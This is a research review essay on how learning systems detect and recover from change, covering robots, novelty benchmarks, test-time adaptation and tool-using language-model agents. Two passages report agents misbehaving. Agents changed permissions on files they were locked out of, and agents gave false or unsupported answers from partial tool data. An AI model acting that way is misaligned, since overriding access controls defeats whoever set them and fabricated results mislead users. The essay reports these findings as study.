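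A perfect Go player would be both strong and impossible to exploit, so the game forces no trade-off between the two. The defences still failed, which suggests that removing the trade-off would not be enough to make trained systems robust.

### What the sets leave out

A set that is easy to write down may not match what people consider a small change. Few people will notice if a photograph is shifted sideways by one pixel, but a pixel on the edge of a black shape against a white wall may change from 0 to 1, about 32 times the limit of 8/255. The shifted photograph is therefore outside the set, and high robust accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model will classify it correctly. Tsipras and colleagues mention shifts and rotations as alternative sets and say that the right choice depends on the task. The limit also permits some of the changes that made people reject the original label.

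None of these scores measures recovery time. Under a constant attack, the best CIFAR-10 model would make about 2,000 extra mistakes in every 10,000 pictures, and nothing would bring its accuracy back from 74% to 94%. Even with a monitor, the loss would be hard to detect, since the correct labels are rarely available when a classifier is in use.

KataGo could detect its losses, because every game ends with a result. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the program while an attacker is still looking for a weakness. The versions they tested had fixed networks, so a program that lost a ring of stones in one game would start the next with the same weakness.

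## Can learning systems recover from changes they were not trained on?

Systems that keep learning during use can recover in ways that KataGo's fixed networks could not. A six-legged robot found a new way to walk within two minutes of being damaged. In another test, an agent finished about two-thirds of its tasks even though its developers had seen only three-quarters of the changes beforehand. But the fastest recoveries came from systems whose designers had prepared a set of alternatives or a list of what might need adjusting.

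### How can a learner tell that something has changed?

A learner has to distinguish a real change from bad luck, because its results vary even in an unchanging world. An alarm that checks each reading separately can miss a small loss that persists. In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM), which adds up such losses.

Suppose a delivery robot has a long record of its scores. Let x be how far a trip's score falls below the old average, in standard deviations, with a negative x for a trip that went better than average. After each trip, the robot updates a total S:

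S ← max(0, S + x − 0.5)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Subtracting 0.5 pulls S back towards zero while nothing has changed. The floor at zero stops a run of good trips from building up credit that would hide a later loss. In this invented run, the robot's average score drops by about one standard deviation after trip 4:

| Trip | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
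| x | 0.3 | −0.8 | 1.1 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 0.9 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 5.1 |

With a threshold of 3, the alarm sounds after trip 9, the fifth since the change. With a threshold of 5, it sounds two trips later. No single trip was bad enough to trigger an alarm set at three standard deviations.

A higher threshold delays detection but reduces false alarms. If the scores are independent and follow a normal curve, the averages are roughly as follows:

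| Threshold h | Trips between false alarms | Trips needed to detect the drop |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 5 | 940 | 10 |
| 8 | 19,000 | 16 |

Raising the threshold by one unit delays detection by about two trips but makes false alarms nearly three times rarer. By comparison, an alarm that sounds whenever a single trip falls three standard deviations short would give a false alarm about every 740 trips and take 44 trips on average to detect the same drop.

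These figures hold only if the scores are independent. If roadworks slow every trip for a week, S can climb past the threshold even though the robot is working normally. The value 0.5 is also better suited to detecting a drop of about one standard deviation than a much smaller one.

### What does a regret bound promise?

Theorists usually study learning in a changing world with a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a few actions. Each action gives a random reward with a fixed average, until the averages change without notice.

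A learner can cope with change by forgetting old evidence. If it averages only the last 100 rewards from each action, it will have dropped all its outdated evidence about an action after 100 more tries, without having to detect the change. But its estimates will never be more precise than a tenth of a standard deviation, even if the world stays the same for years. Restarting on a fixed schedule has a similar drawback. Fang Liu, Joohyun Lee and Ness Shroff (2018) instead attached a cumulative-sum test to each action and cleared the learner's estimates when a test signalled a change. Their learner also has to try every action now and then, because no test can detect a change in an action that the learner never takes. The grid-world agents of 2006 had this problem when penalties turned into rewards.

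Regret measures how much a learner loses by not always choosing the best action. At each step, it is the average reward of the action that is best at that moment minus the average reward of the action the learner chose. A regret bound limits the total. For the better methods, if the averages change C times in T steps, the total grows no faster than about

√(C × T)

ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of actions. With four changes in 10,000 steps, this gives 200, or 0.02 per step. With the same four changes in a million steps, it gives 2,000, or only 0.002 per step. If the world instead keeps changing every 2,500 steps, a million steps contain 400 changes and the figure stays at 0.02 per step. The learner therefore approaches the best possible performance only if changes become rarer.

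Chen-Yu Wei and Haipeng Luo (2021) extended such guarantees to reinforcement learning, where an action also affects what the learner can do next. Their method takes a learner designed for an unchanging world, runs tests for change alongside it, and restarts it when a test detects a change. The method doesn't require advance knowledge of how often the world will change.

A regret bound does not specify how the losses are spread over time. They can all come just after a change, so a learner could satisfy the bound while performing terribly for a while. The bandit version also assumes that the learner survives every action it tries and that its fixed list of actions includes a good one. For a robot that has lost a leg, a person or another process has to supply a gait that works without that leg.

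### Robots that recover from damage

In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson demonstrated a four-legged robot that worked out how its own body was put together. The robot made a movement and recorded how its body tilted. A program then searched for simulated bodies that would have produced the same readings, and chose the next movement by finding one that would make those bodies tilt most differently from each other. After 16 movements, the program used the best simulated body to design a gait, and the robot walked. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the robot repeated the process and found a limping gait that suited its new shape.

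The method needed few physical movements but a great many simulated ones. The program already had a simulator and a description of the robot's parts, but it had to discover how the parts were connected and, after the damage, which of them had changed.

Antoine Cully and colleagues (2015) did most of the computing before their six-legged robot was damaged. A controller with 36 parameters moved the robot, and they described each gait by the share of time that each leg touched the ground. Over about two weeks, a computer simulated 40 million gaits and kept the fastest one it found for each pattern of ground contact, producing a map of about 13,000 different gaits.

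After damage, the robot searches the map. Suppose the map's fastest gait should reach 0.32 metres per second, but the damaged robot reaches only 0.04. The program lowers its predictions for gaits that use the legs in a similar way, then tries a very different one, which reaches 0.23. The search stops once a tested gait reaches at least 90% of the highest speed the program now predicts for any gait. If that prediction is 0.25, the threshold is 0.225, so the robot keeps the second gait.

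Cully and colleagues damaged a walking robot in five ways, including broken and missing legs, and it found a working gait in under two minutes. They also tested a robot arm with 14 kinds of joint damage. Neither robot had to diagnose the damage.

The computer had simulated only an intact six-legged robot, so nobody had prepared a gait for a particular injury. But the researchers had sorted the gaits by leg use to make sure that, for each leg, the map included gaits that hardly used it. A robot with a damaged leg needs such a gait. The researchers also chose to measure walking speed. The map would help much less with a fault that slowed every gait equally, such as a failing battery. The researchers had prepared a varied set of responses instead of a list of injuries, much as Schmill and colleagues recommended in 2008.

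Two projects from 2025 took this work further. Yuhang Hu, Jiong Lin and Hod Lipson had a robot learn a model of its body from video of itself moving, then use the model to detect damage and adjust. LocoFormer, by Min Liu, Deepak Pathak and Ananye Agarwal, is probably the stronger successor. They trained a single network to control a wide variety of computer-generated robots and gave it a memory long enough to span several attempts. It could control real robots it had not trained on, cope with motor failures and added weight, and use a fall in one attempt to do better in the next. The network's parameters don't change while it does this, because it infers what kind of body it has from recent experience. The approach extends domain randomisation from friction and lighting to bodies. This prepared the network for far more than a map for one robot would, but an injured robot may still resemble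 some of the odd bodies it trained on.

### Changes hidden from the developers

In all these robot experiments, the people who built the system also chose the damage. A US military research programme tried to separate the two jobs. DARPA (2019) announced SAIL-ON, short for Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty, to develop systems that could cope with unfamiliar conditions. According to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020), the programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023.

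*NovPhy* (2023) gives the SAIL-ON programme's definition of novelty as a situation that violates the explicit or implicit assumptions in an agent's model of the external world. Such a situation does not have to affect performance, so this definition is broader than Anderson and Perlis's "perturbation". SAIL-ON's researchers sorted novelties into a hierarchy of eight levels, which *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists as objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

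One test world was Polycraft, a modified version of the building game Minecraft. An agent there must make a pogo stick by cutting trees, mining, trading and collecting rubber, while a rival competes for the same materials. *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds* (Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues) describes an agent from Tufts University that plans with explicit rules. When a prediction fails, the agent treats the failure as a sign that its knowledge is incomplete and experiments, for example by trying the failed action on a different kind of tree.

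A separate team ran the evaluation behind what the paper calls a "novelty firewall". The developers had access to 216 of the 288 novelties while they built the agent, and the evaluators hid the other 72. Each trial had 50 games. The first 5 to 20 were normal, and then one novelty appeared without warning and stayed until the end.

A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent reported a novelty after the change and hadn't reported one before it. The evaluators measured recovery by how often the agent made the pogo stick in games after the change, and by its average score across those games as a percentage of what an ordinary planner had scored before the change. The agent earned points for making the pogo stick and lost some for every action, and a failed game scored zero.

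| Agent | Correct detections | Games won after the change | Score compared with the ordinary planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and experiments only | 83.3% | 64.4% | 73.5% |
| With a model of how other characters behave | 86.1% | 64.0% | 72.4% |
| With reinforcement learning as a last resort | 84.7% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| With both | 88.7% | 61.9% | 68.1% |

The version that was best at detecting changes was the worst at recovering from them. Goel and colleagues attribute this to an interaction between the two additions. When the reinforcement learner experimented, it altered the world, and other characters changed their behaviour in response. The model of those characters then detected another novelty, which led to more experiments. Goel and colleagues ran each version through the full set only once because of the computing required, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

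A higher detection rate also didn't always mean better recovery. When the environment itself changed, for example when wind began pushing the player around, the basic agent detected the change in 92% of trials but won only 41% of the games. Detecting the wind didn't give it a way to deal with it. When a known character began to act differently, the agent detected only 61% of the changes yet won 94% of the games, because most of these changes barely affected its task and missing them did little harm.

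Two cases show how the agent recovered. In one, the usual way of collecting rubber from a tap on a tree stopped working, and the agent had to break the tap instead. Its developers had limited the variations it could try, to keep the search manageable, and breaking the tap was not among them. It succeeded only on the rare occasions when the rival happened to cut down the tree. The agent then broke the tap to move it and found rubber in its inventory. In the other case, new birch trees yielded no rubber. The version with reinforcement learning learned to chop down all the birches, so the planner could choose only oaks. This worked in the game, but in a real forest it would be a wasteful way to avoid choosing the wrong tree.

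This is the closest thing to a fair test of the 2005 proposal, because the agent had no warning of the change, its developers hadn't chosen all the changes, and detecting a change wasn't enough to earn a good score. The result is encouraging, but the averages combine known and concealed novelties, so they don't show how well the agent handled the concealed ones. For example, an agent that won 70% of games with known novelties and 48% with concealed ones would have about the same average as the basic agent.

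The system's picture-based detector has separate results. Its developers set its threshold so that 95% of its alarms were correct on known novelties. On the outside team's novelties, 85% were correct. The detector caught a larger share of these than of the known novelties, but it also raised false alarms in about 30% of normal games, up from 19%.

Goel and colleagues concede that designers of such agents must anticipate novelties to some extent, because the agent needs initial categories to describe the world. They also warn that when actions can't be undone, an agent's experiments might leave it with no way to reach its goal.

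### HYDRA

*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, an agent that closely resembles the metacognitive loop. HYDRA plans with an explicit model of how its world works. It simulates the expected results of its actions, compares them with what happened, and treats a large enough difference as an anomaly. It then searches for a change to the model that would explain the observations, preferring simple changes.

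In one test, HYDRA had to keep a pole upright on a cart for 200 steps. After seven attempts, the experimenters made the cart ten times heavier. HYDRA's score fell to about 40% of the maximum, then returned to nearly 100% in as few as six attempts. The score of a deep Q-network, a Q-learner that uses a neural network instead of a table, fell to about 20% and had reached only about 40% after 300 attempts.

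The repair was easy to interpret. HYDRA raised the cart's mass in its simulation from 1 to 10, in steps of 1, and the simulation matched the observations again. Searching only for single changes took 1.3 seconds on average.

HYDRA could do this because its designers had put the cart's mass on a list of adjustable quantities, along with gravity, the length of the pole and the force of a push, and had chosen the size of each adjustment. HYDRA was not given the quantity that would change, but that quantity was on the list. Mohan and colleagues used publicly available novelties and chose ones they expected the method to handle, so these results are weaker evidence about unforeseen change than a test whose novelties were hidden from the designers. The Q-network was also a weak baseline. A network with memory that had trained on carts of many different masses would have been harder to beat.

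HYDRA recovered more slowly in a version of the game Angry Birds where stronger gravity made the birds fall short. It regained its earlier performance by the 28th game, about 20 games after the change. One of its monitors, which compared predicted with actual rewards, reliably detected birds that had stopped responding to gravity, scoring 0.91 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. It scored only 0.53 to 0.54 for a new kind of block, a new bird and a storm. A separate monitor for unfamiliar objects caught most new types but misclassified an orange bird as a red one, though HYDRA could still play with the orange bird.

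HYDRA also benefited from a change that made its task easier. In Polycraft, the experimenters made trees yield more logs than usual. HYDRA predicts the result of each action, so it could detect the surplus, but only after cutting a tree. It then updated its model and made shorter plans, and its average score rose from about 10,000 to 15,000.

Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue in *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning* that a fully developed system should not only recover from adverse events but become better at handling them through experience, as the immune system does. The Polycraft trials introduced one lasting change at a time, so they could not show whether an agent that had recovered from one novelty would recover faster from the next.

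### Learning without correct answers

HYDRA can compare its predictions with what happens next, but a deployed image classifier rarely can. Test-time adaptation still adjusts the classifier, using only the unlabelled images it receives.

A well-known method is Tent, by Dequan Wang, Evan Shelhamer and colleagues (2021). It measures how uncertain a network is about an image by the entropy of its answer:

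H = −Σ p ln p

where the sum runs over the probabilities p that the network gives to each label. Tent adjusts a small share of the network's parameters to reduce the average entropy of each batch of images. On ImageNet pictures with added noise, blur and similar damage, this cut the error rate from about 60% to 44%. It works because networks tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so changes that make the answers more certain often make them more accurate too.

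Lower entropy doesn't always mean better answers. Suppose a network gives a blurred picture a 60% chance of being a cat and a 40% chance of being a dog. The entropy is 0.67. Moving the probabilities to 90% and 10% reduces it to 0.33, whether or not the picture shows a cat. If it shows a dog, the update reinforces the mistake and makes the network more likely to label similar dogs as cats. After enough such updates, the network may give nearly every picture the same label with near certainty, which is close to perfect by Tent's measure because the entropy is almost zero.

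Ori Press and colleagues (2023) tested adaptation methods on long streams of images whose damage kept changing. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted, including some designed to prevent collapse. They then tried restoring the original network at regular intervals, which matched or beat the other methods on every benchmark they used. Restoring the network limits how long its errors can build on one another, and nobody has to judge whether something has gone wrong. However, the original network must still work tolerably under the new conditions.

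### Can a learner judge its own learning?

Regular resets also discard what the network has learned correctly. A learner that could detect when its own learning had become unreliable might avoid this, and two papers from January 2026 try to build one.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, give a reinforcement learner a trust level between 0 and 1. The lower the trust, the lower the learning rate. Trust falls by 0.05 if the errors in the learner's predictions of future reward become more erratic than they have been on average recently, and rises by 0.02 otherwise. Ten bad updates can therefore reduce trust by 0.5, which takes 25 good updates to restore.

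One experiment added random noise to half of a simulated running robot's rewards. One of the new method's five training runs failed, compared with two of five for the best rival method. The new method's average final score was about twice as high, but scores varied so much between runs that five are too few to establish a difference. The paper measures bad outcomes by averaging the worst 20% of runs, which here means a single run, and by that measure the new method did worse than the rival (−26 against −7). In a separate comparison under steady noise, the learner did better without regulating its trust. When the noise grew during training, regulation reduced the failures from two runs to one.

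Even if the method proves reliable, it suits only some kinds of problems. The learner should learn less from erratic prediction errors if they come from corrupt rewards, but more if they come from a change in the world. The grid-world agents responded to surprises by exploring or starting again, which is nearly the opposite of lowering the learning rate. The robot experiments corrupted the rewards but left the robot and its task unchanged, so they can't show whether the learner would distinguish corrupt rewards from a changed world.

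In *Learning to Trust Experience*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) present a learner that gives less weight to an experience if the learner's own choices in that situation keep shifting. When random values replaced 30% of the rewards, this method raised the worst score among five runs from 383 to 634, but raised the average only from 805 to 854.

The same paper reports that a system can recover its accuracy while its internal beliefs stay wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort images into ten classes. For the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps, they changed the label "3" to "8" and "5" to "6". The network then received correct labels and reached about 98% accuracy. Its entropy had fallen during the false-label phase and stayed low afterwards, which they interpret as "epistemic lock-in", a lasting distortion from the early labels.

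Low entropy shows only that the network was confident. A network that is right 98% of the time should be confident, and one trained on correct labels from the start would probably have low entropy too, so the experiment should have included such a network for comparison. Zhang and colleagues also found that entropy could distinguish steps with false labels from later ones fairly well, scoring 0.81 where guessing gets 0.5. But the false labels always came first, and entropy normally falls as a network learns, so entropy might have separated early steps from late ones just as well without any false labels.

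Anderson and Perlis define recovery by performance, so this network had recovered once its accuracy returned, even if errors remained inside it. If those errors affected only rare images, an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss them. A more direct way to look for them would be to test the network on badly written 3s and 5s and compare it with one that had never received false labels.

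## Has broad training made language-model agents less brittle?

A large language model trains on a huge amount of text, including medical textbooks, repair manuals and many accounts of things going wrong. If brittleness comes from a lack of general knowledge, as the builders of Cyc believed, the model should be much less brittle than an expert system like MYCIN, because far fewer situations are new to it.

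A language-model agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a web search, a database or a file system. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result goes into the text that the model reads before choosing its next step.

These agents can handle many problems that would have stopped MYCIN. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks of 5 to 15 steps each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of them from a written request and a list of tools. Agents can also remove obstacles without being told how. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) let agents change the permissions on files they couldn't open. DeepSeek-V4's success on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, though in a real system somebody may have locked the file for a reason. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B improved only from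 0% to 4.2%.

An agent can be this capable and still be brittle. Researchers test for brittleness by taking tasks that agents can do, changing something small, and measuring how much worse the agents perform.

### Reworded requests and renamed fields

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which often require web browsing and several steps of reasoning, and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They reworded each request in five ways, with typos and casual phrasing. In separate tests, they renamed fields and changed date formats in the tools, or made tool calls fail at random. A model's robustness was its accuracy after the change divided by its accuracy before, capped at 1, so a fall from 80% to 60%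 gives 0.75.

Most models scored close to 1 when fields had new names, which is good evidence for the hypothesis. An agent usually keeps working when it receives "flightNumber" instead of "flight_number", or "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00:00", whereas a programmer would have had to adapt most older software.

Rewording the tasks hurt performance more. Most leading models lost little accuracy on τ-bench, but several dropped sharply on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service task leaves few sensible actions however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of an open-ended question can lead an agent to search for the wrong thing. The latest models handled rewording modestly better.

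Some of the rewordings weren't equivalent to the originals. GPT-4o, which wrote the variants, turned a question about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands into one about the population of Paris, so the agent no longer had to work out which city was meant. If GPT-4o dropped details from other questions, its rewording caused some of the agents' errors.

Typos can also lower a model's performance when it isn't using tools. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o, reasoning step by step, solved 90% of a sample of 100 maths problems, but only 70% after the experimenters swapped letters in the text. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so this is weak evidence about current models.

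Steady average accuracy doesn't prove that a change to the input was harmless. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) argues that irrelevant text can flip individual answers while overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right. With an unrelated paragraph added, it gets ten of those 80 wrong but ten of the other 20 right. If robustness is accuracy after the change divided by accuracy before, the model scores 1, although the result changed for a fifth of the questions. Some flips would occur even without the added text, since Rabanser and colleagues found that agents often succeed on one attempt at a task and fail on the next.

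### Failing tools

The models in that study also scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. According to the paper's pseudocode, each call had a 20% chance of a fault. The software then retried the call up to three times by itself, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. An error reached the agent only if all three retries failed, which has a probability of

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021

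or about 2% of calls. An agent that made ten calls per task would get through about four tasks in five without a single error.

Harsher tests cause much bigger losses. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gave each tool call a 40% chance of failing or returning bad data, up to five times per task, and blocked some tools completely. It tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and performance fell in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. Larger models also did worse, with Qwen3-235B falling from 57.9% to 42.1% on one set of retail tasks and MiniMax-M2.5 from 91.2% to 71.1% on telecoms tasks.

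ToolMaze puts a fault at a chosen point in each task. The tool either reports an error or returns a wrong value in the right format, and the fault is either temporary or permanent. The table gives the share of tasks completed, averaged over these four kinds of fault. The last column gives results when a prompt warned the agent that tools might fail and suggested what to do.

| Model | No fault | With a fault | With a fault and a warning |
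|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 70.0% | 31.2% | 43.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.0% | 21.9% | 42.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.3% | 26.4% | 46.3% |

For temporary errors, the warning raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 49.0% to 75.5%, almost its fault-free score. Sonnet could evidently recover from these errors but often didn't by default. It did much worse with wrong values, completing only about 6% of those tasks without the warning and 25 to 28% with it.

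Zhu and colleagues also measured recovery separately from task success. They counted an agent as recovered if it retried after a temporary fault, worked around a permanent one, or stopped when no workaround existed. With the warning, the models recovered on average from 81% of temporary errors and 38% of permanent errors, but from only 28% of temporary wrong values and 18% of permanent wrong values.

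Scale improved recovery from faults less than it improved ordinary performance. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points in fault-free success but only 4.9 points in recovery. Zhu and colleagues conclude that models may need specific training in recovery. This is plausible, but the six models come from several developers and differ in more than size, so the exact ratio means little.

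Newer models seem to recover from faults more often. Kaynar and colleagues put nine kinds of fault into 30 tasks with real files and databases. Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, both from 2024, reached the right answer in 19% and 33% of runs with a fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 63% and DeepSeek-V4 in 68%. Some of that difference probably comes from general ability rather than skill at recovery.

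### Moved cameras and objects

Vision-language-action models control robots. They take in camera images and a written instruction and output movements, and many build on models that first trained on images and text from the web. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten versions of such models on simulated tasks, such as picking up a tin of soup, under seven kinds of change. These are the success rates for three of the models, in percent:

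| Model | Unchanged | Camera moved | Robot starts in another pose | Instruction reworded | Objects moved or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 34.3 |

These are collapses in Woods's sense, since a new camera angle took UniVLA from near-perfect to almost useless.

OpenVLA-OFT's good score for reworded instructions is misleading, because rewording doesn't affect a model that ignores its instructions. When Fei and colleagues gave it no instruction at all, it did about as well as before on one group of tasks. When they changed "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce", success fell almost to zero, and the models tended to carry on with the original task.

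The results were similar for objects. Several models performed well with extra objects in the scene but failed when the target object was in a different place, which suggests that they had memorised where to reach.

Newer models are much more robust. Across the seven kinds of change, OpenVLA-OFT averaged about 73% and π0 about 56%. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 85.7% for π0.5, a successor to π0, and 87.8% for its own model, which scored 98.2% on the original tasks and 96.2% when the robot started in a different pose. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports a larger drop for another recent model, from 96.75% to 80.03%, with no extra training on the changed scenes.

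Broad training may not be the main reason for this progress. The ΔWAM model got the best overall score without the large-scale robot pretraining that several other models had. Fei and colleagues credit varied training data for the robustness of some models and name π0 as an example, but π0 had the largest drop of all ten when the robot's starting pose changed. Robustness also depends on sensors. Three models still completed between 43% and 67% of their tasks with the main camera blacked out and only the robot's wrist camera working, which helps explain why poor lighting did them little harm.

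A single robustness score can't summarise all this. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) found that robot models rank differently under visual changes than under reworded instructions, and that even two tests of rewording give different rankings. These tests also measure only the initial drop in performance, not recovery.

### What the agent's loop lacks

A language-model agent acts, reads the result and tries again, which resembles the note, assess and guide steps of the metacognitive loop. An error message signals the anomaly, the model assesses it in its written reasoning, and the next tool call is the response. Broad training helps greatly with assessing and responding, because the model can suggest causes and remedies that no designer listed.

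Language-model agents are weakest at noticing that something has gone wrong. Unlike the metacognitive loop, an ordinary agent usually doesn't write down a prediction before it calls a tool, so if the tool reports no error, the model has to infer the problem from the result alone.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how often agents notice faulty tool results. Six models attempted 24 tasks, and one tool call in each returned either an explicit error or a plausible wrong value, such as a number that was 20 to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error and 58.8% of those with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable cases where the tool had worked properly, so some of the 58.8% may not reflect real detection.

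Kraishan then told two of the models to check after every call whether the result was what they expected. Detection of wrong values barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%. One likely reason is that the instruction didn't give the models any expected values to compare the results with. For example, a model can't tell that a fuel reading is 30% too high without other information about how much fuel is in the tank.

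The warning in ToolMaze worked much better, raising Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with temporary wrong values from 7% to 43%. This may be because ToolMaze's wrong values can be absurd, such as a negative number of items in stock. An agent can reject an absurd value using general knowledge, but that isn't enough to reject a plausible number that happens to be wrong.

Incomplete data is especially likely to mislead agents. In one of Kaynar and colleagues' tasks, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales file, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. When tools returned partial results like this, the agent made a false or unsupported claim in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied access to a file, that happened in 15.3% of runs, and agents usually said they couldn't get the data.

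Extra reasoning has mixed effects. In Kraishan's experiment, models trained to reason at length were 9.3 percentage points less likely than their ordinary counterparts to notice a fault and 10.4 points more likely to change their next action. They recovered no more often. But when Kaynar and colleagues stopped their agents from writing out their reasoning, false or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% of runs. Some written reasoning seems to help an agent question its data, though more may not help further.

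Noticing a fault also doesn't guarantee recovery. Kraishan found no clear link between noticing and recovering after allowing for the type of fault and the model. Part of the trouble is that success is hard to define when results vary so much. Two runs of the same task by the same model with no fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. Only the loss of a tool clearly lowered that figure, to 39.9%. Wrong values left it at 60.4%, but the measure covers changes to the environment and not what the agent tells the user, so it misses much of the damage a wrong value can do.

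### Self-correction

A model can also review its own work after finishing. In early experiments in 2024, Jie Huang and colleagues found that models often made their answers worse when revising them without outside feedback.

Simple arithmetic shows why this is hard. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first. If the model then fixes a share f of its wrong answers and spoils a share s of its right ones, its accuracy changes by

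(1 − a) × f − a × s

For its corrections to raise accuracy, a model that starts at 74% must fix wrong answers at more than 2.8 times the rate at which it makes right ones wrong. At 95%, the ratio must exceed 19. A more accurate model therefore has to be more selective about what it corrects. This is the same trade-off as for false alarms in the metacognitive loop.

Results have improved since then. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) reports that Phi-4-reasoning raised its score on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning, from 74.00% to 78.32% by revising its answers. It could have done so by, for example, fixing 30% of its wrong answers and spoiling just under 5% of its right ones. This shows that unaided self-correction can work, but one model's gain on one test doesn't establish that it usually does. Researchers have also begun using reinforcement learning to train models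 specifically to check and correct themselves.

Models seem less likely to correct a false claim in their own reasoning than the same claim elsewhere in a conversation. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) reports that when a false claim was moved word for word from a model's reasoning to another part of the conversation, such as the user's message, correction rates rose by 23 to 93 percentage points. The models could clearly correct the claim, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain why they often left it uncorrected in their own reasoning.

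Feedback from outside is more dependable, especially when it names the acceptable alternatives. In another experiment that Woo and colleagues describe, such feedback raised the number of tasks one model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50.

The position of feedback in the conversation also matters. Woo and colleagues found that after a temporary error, five of six open models repeated the failed call at most 37% of the time, even though repeating it was the right response. They then added a new message in the user's turn that restated the error and told the model whether to retry, correct the call or stop. This raised success on ToolMaze's explicit errors by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion, but produced no measurable gain on Kraishan's tasks. The models did not have to diagnose the errors themselves, because the software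 had already done so.

### Adding a monitor

Several research groups have added something like a metacognitive loop to language-model agents. Kaynar and colleagues had a second language model watch the agent and step in after an error. The second model's prompt listed five patterns of failure, such as repeating the same failing call, and a remedy for each. The prompt thus resembled a short version of the ontologies from 2008.

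In an early version, the monitor also judged whether the agent's final answer was false. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones. The team replaced most of this judgement with ordinary code that recalculated totals and checked whether the answer's main figures appeared in any tool's output. A veto only prompted the agent to revise its answer once, so false alarms did less harm.

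With the full monitor, correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3% of runs, and false or unsupported ones fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of that gain may come from the monitor's use of Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. But the rate of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points for Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the two strongest agents.

The monitor was least useful for partial data, where it reduced false or unsupported answers only from 38.3% to 32.1%. It activated only after an error appeared, and in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never acted. The code checks didn't help much either, because a total calculated from half the rows matches the rows the agent received. To catch the mistake, the monitor would have needed the file's expected row count.

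*Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) supplies such expectations through software that learns rules about normal results from earlier runs on other tasks, or takes them from a tool's published description. One rule might be that prices are never negative. If a result breaks a rule, the agent still receives it, along with a note that names the violation and lists alternative tools. This raised completion on ToolMaze from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models.

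When Panthi and Abdelfattah removed the list of tools and left the rest of the note, the gain disappeared. This counts against Anderson and Perlis's suggestion that noticing a problem is often valuable in itself, at least when nobody is available to help. Detection also fell to 46% on a set of incidents that included faults outside the learned rules. Learned expectations therefore have the same weakness as a designer's list, although software can write a much longer list.

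Chen and colleagues focused on how an agent chooses its response to an error. They gave an agent a record of how often tasks had recovered after each type of error with each tool, along with a list of alternative tools and rules for when to retry or stop. On retail tasks where tools failed, this raised the success rate of a small model, Qwen3-4B, from 20.1% to 36.9%. Training the model to recover, without the record, raised it to 26.4%, and combining the two raised it to 40.8%. The same model completed about 64% of the tasks when the tools worked, so the combination recovered a little under half of the loss. However, the record was updated using the benchmark's assessment of each finished task, and agents in real use rarely get such clear feedback.

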